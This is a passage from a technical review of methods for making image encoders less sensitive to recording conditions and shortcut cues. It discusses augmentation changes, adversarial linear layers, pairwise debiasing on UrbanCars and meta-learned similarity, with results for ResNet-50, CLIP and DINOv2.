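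An experiment by Rippel and colleagues provides better evidence for the clusters. They merged random pairs of classes during training, then tried to recover the original classes. Their method had an error of 28.6%, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training, and worked best with 16 clusters. Nearest neighbours were also more likely to share visible attributes such as stripes, although training used no attribute labels. Training was slower, however, with regular pauses to compute new embeddings for the whole training set.

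This approach can reduce the distortion caused by labels without reducing the influence of recording conditions. In one of the resulting maps, manta rays photographed with people lay near other animals photographed with people, while manta rays in deep water lay near sharks. Photos of beagles taken by day and by night could likewise form separate clusters.

### Changing the augmentations

Augmentations, which are random alterations to the training images, can make a recording condition less useful as a cue without anyone having to label it. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a standard set of augmentations, then with some removed or others added. Removing any one of the standard augmentations usually made the encoder more sensitive to recording conditions. Adding blur reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on sensitivity to traces of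 the camera. Combining blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

The same combination improved accuracy on three test sets that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Test set | Standard alterations | With blur, colour changes and greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (digitally corrupted photographs) | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 34.5% | 37.7% |
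| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 26.4% | 30.0% |

The researchers argue that an encoder that relies less on metadata shortcuts should do better on unusual pictures, because the shortcuts fail there. This is plausible, but most of the drawings have no colour, so training on greyscale pictures would probably help with them even if it didn't reduce the encoder's reliance on traces of compression or cameras.

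Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.3% with a $k$-NN classifier on ImageNet. The drop could be larger in domains where colour or fine texture distinguishes the classes, as it does for some flowers and tissue samples.

### Adding a linear layer to a finished encoder

Few users of a released encoder have the resources to retrain it, so Stojnić and colleagues also tested a correction that leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies each embedding by a square matrix. In the six-picture example, multiplying the third number by 0.1 turns encoder B's embeddings into encoder A's, so a single linear layer can stop lighting from dominating the distances.

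To find a suitable matrix, they trained the layer $f$ against a linear classifier $h$ that tried to identify JPEG settings:

1. They recompressed ImageNet pictures with different JPEG settings, so that they knew the setting of each one. The layer started as the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
2. They kept $f$ fixed and trained $h$ to predict the setting from the output of $f$.
3. They kept $h$ fixed and trained $f$ to make the prediction fail.
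4. They repeated the second and third steps ten times, with ten passes through the data for each step.

Retraining $h$ in every round matters because $f$ may only have moved the information to a direction that the old classifier ignores. For $N$ embeddings $x_i$ with settings $m_i$, the loss for $f$ is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot x_i}{\tau}\right)-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i\ne j\\ m_i=m_j}}\log\!\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,h(f(x_i))\big).$$

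The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a score into a value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps each new embedding close to the old one. The second pushes apart the embeddings of pictures that share a JPEG setting. The third penalises the difference between the classifier's output and $u$, the uniform distribution over settings.

An ideal linear probe can detect a direction unless $f$ shrinks it to zero, but shrinking it even partly is enough to change which images are neighbours, as with encoders A and B. This may be why the layer reduced the influence of JPEG settings on neighbours proportionally more than it reduced probe accuracy. The table compares both remedies on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

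| | No remedy | Augmentations | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG setting (16.7% by chance) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe accuracy, camera manufacturer (11.1% by chance) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Gap between "pos-same" and "neg-same", JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gap between "pos-same" and "neg-same", resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Drop in recall when wrong answers share the query's camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
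| $k$-NN accuracy on ImageNet | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Stojnić and colleagues also added such a layer to released encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. The layer consistently reduced their sensitivity to recording conditions, and their ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On the three unusual test sets, it often raised accuracy for the most sensitive encoders, such as CLIP, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

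The second term of the loss may explain this harm, because it pushes apart any two pictures with the same JPEG setting, even if both show huskies. An encoder that contains little information about compression gains less from this and can still lose useful similarity. Users who want to detect generated images might also prefer to keep the sensitivity to compression, since it helps some detectors.

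### Using close pairs from different classes

The adversarial layer needs labels for at least one recording condition, while the method in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* needs only class labels. It is tested mainly on UrbanCars, a set of images of city and country cars that Li and colleagues made for their 2023 work on multiple shortcuts. Most city cars appear on a city background next to a city object, such as a fire hydrant, and most country cars on a country background next to a country object.

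In CLIP's embedding space, two pictures with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584, so the background mattered almost as much as the class. Of 16 million pairs from different classes, 18.1% shared a background, an object or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 closest pairs. Examining the closest pairs can therefore reveal the bias without anyone having to specify it first.

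The method learns a matrix that pushes such pairs apart and pulls together distant pairs from the same class. If $s$ is a pair's cosine after the correction, the loss is

$$\underset{\text{close pairs, different classes}}{\text{average}}\max(0,\,s-m_1)\;+\;\underset{\text{distant pairs, same class}}{\text{average}}\max(0,\,m_2-s).$$

The limits $m_1$ and $m_2$ stop the training from moving pairs further than necessary. With a linear classifier on the corrected embeddings, accuracy on the worst group, cars whose background and object both broke the pattern, rose from 38.7% to 81.2%, and overall accuracy also rose.

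The reported percentages are consistent with a worst group of only 62 pictures, but a gain of more than 40 points is far too large to be chance. DINOv3, which had much less of this bias to begin with, rose only from 80.6% to 83.9% on the same measure, or two more correct pictures if the group has 62.

The method needs some pictures that break the pattern, because each revealing pair contains one. It therefore wouldn't work on a fully biased set, whereas BiasEdit can create the missing pictures. Overlapping classes are also a problem. In ImageNet, the closest pairs from different classes would include laptops labelled "laptop" and "notebook". Pushing them apart could exaggerate an accidental difference between the two sets of pictures, creating a new shortcut. The benchmarks don't test this, because they have few classes, with clearer differences in meaning.

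Linear corrections in general have the same limits as a linear probe, so they are better suited to metadata imbalance than to class overlap.

### Learning a new similarity structure from many tasks

A linear layer can also reorganise the embedding space without class labels or a known bias. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained one on 7,251 small tasks. Each task came from one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for CLIP, such as small animals or fabric items. The linear layer transformed each picture's embedding and passed it to a transformer. The transformer processed 120 pictures in sequence, received the correct answer after each one, and had to infer the task along the way.

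After training, the researchers discarded the transformer and kept the layer. They did this for CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder, without changing the encoders. For all four, the new cosine similarities better predicted which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out. Animals, plants and food moved further from clothing, furniture and vehicles, and individual classes became more distinct. A layer trained on the same tasks, but with a separate output for each task, was less human-like in most tests, so having to infer the task seems to matter.

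The study measured agreement with people, not dataset bias. People presumably pay little attention to JPEG settings when they choose the odd one out, so the layer may have reduced the weight of the traces these settings leave, but Demircan and colleagues didn't test this. They also acknowledge that the tasks inherit CLIP's biases. For example, if one of the dictionary's concepts is "beach", training rewards features that identify beaches.

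### When one shortcut replaces another

Li and colleagues found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. If the background and a nearby object both predict the type of car, a classifier that can no longer use the background can still lower its error by relying more on the nearby object.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing* found related failures with frozen CLIP embeddings. Some debiasing methods ask a language model to guess the likely biases, then remove the corresponding directions from the embeddings. On UrbanCars, one of these methods, PRISM, lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.7% to 3.2%. When the researchers named both real shortcuts themselves, worst-group accuracy was still only 17.7%.

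The paper suggests that these methods also remove information about the cars, which fits the fall in overall accuracy. It also suggests that the directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. This explanation fits less well, because overlap should make it easier to remove both. If two directions have cosine $\rho$, removing the first leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the second, which is 81% here and would be 100% if the directions were at right angles.

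For metadata, Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite. Training the linear layer only against JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. One possible reason is that the traces overlap. By the same formula, if two traces had a cosine of 0.9, removing one would leave only 44% of the other. Training also used no class labels, so it didn't reward the layer for finding a replacement cue.

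The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Stojnić and colleagues measured the influence of recording conditions, not reliance on backgrounds or nearby objects, so that reliance could have increased after the change in augmentations. The improved accuracy on drawings, which often lack a background, is mild evidence against a large increase.

A method can also treat several biases together if they are known. Seo and colleagues tried this on photographs of celebrities in which smiling was correlated with being young and female. Editing both age and gender raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 46.9% to 63.4%, while accuracy on pictures like those in training stayed at about 96.5%.
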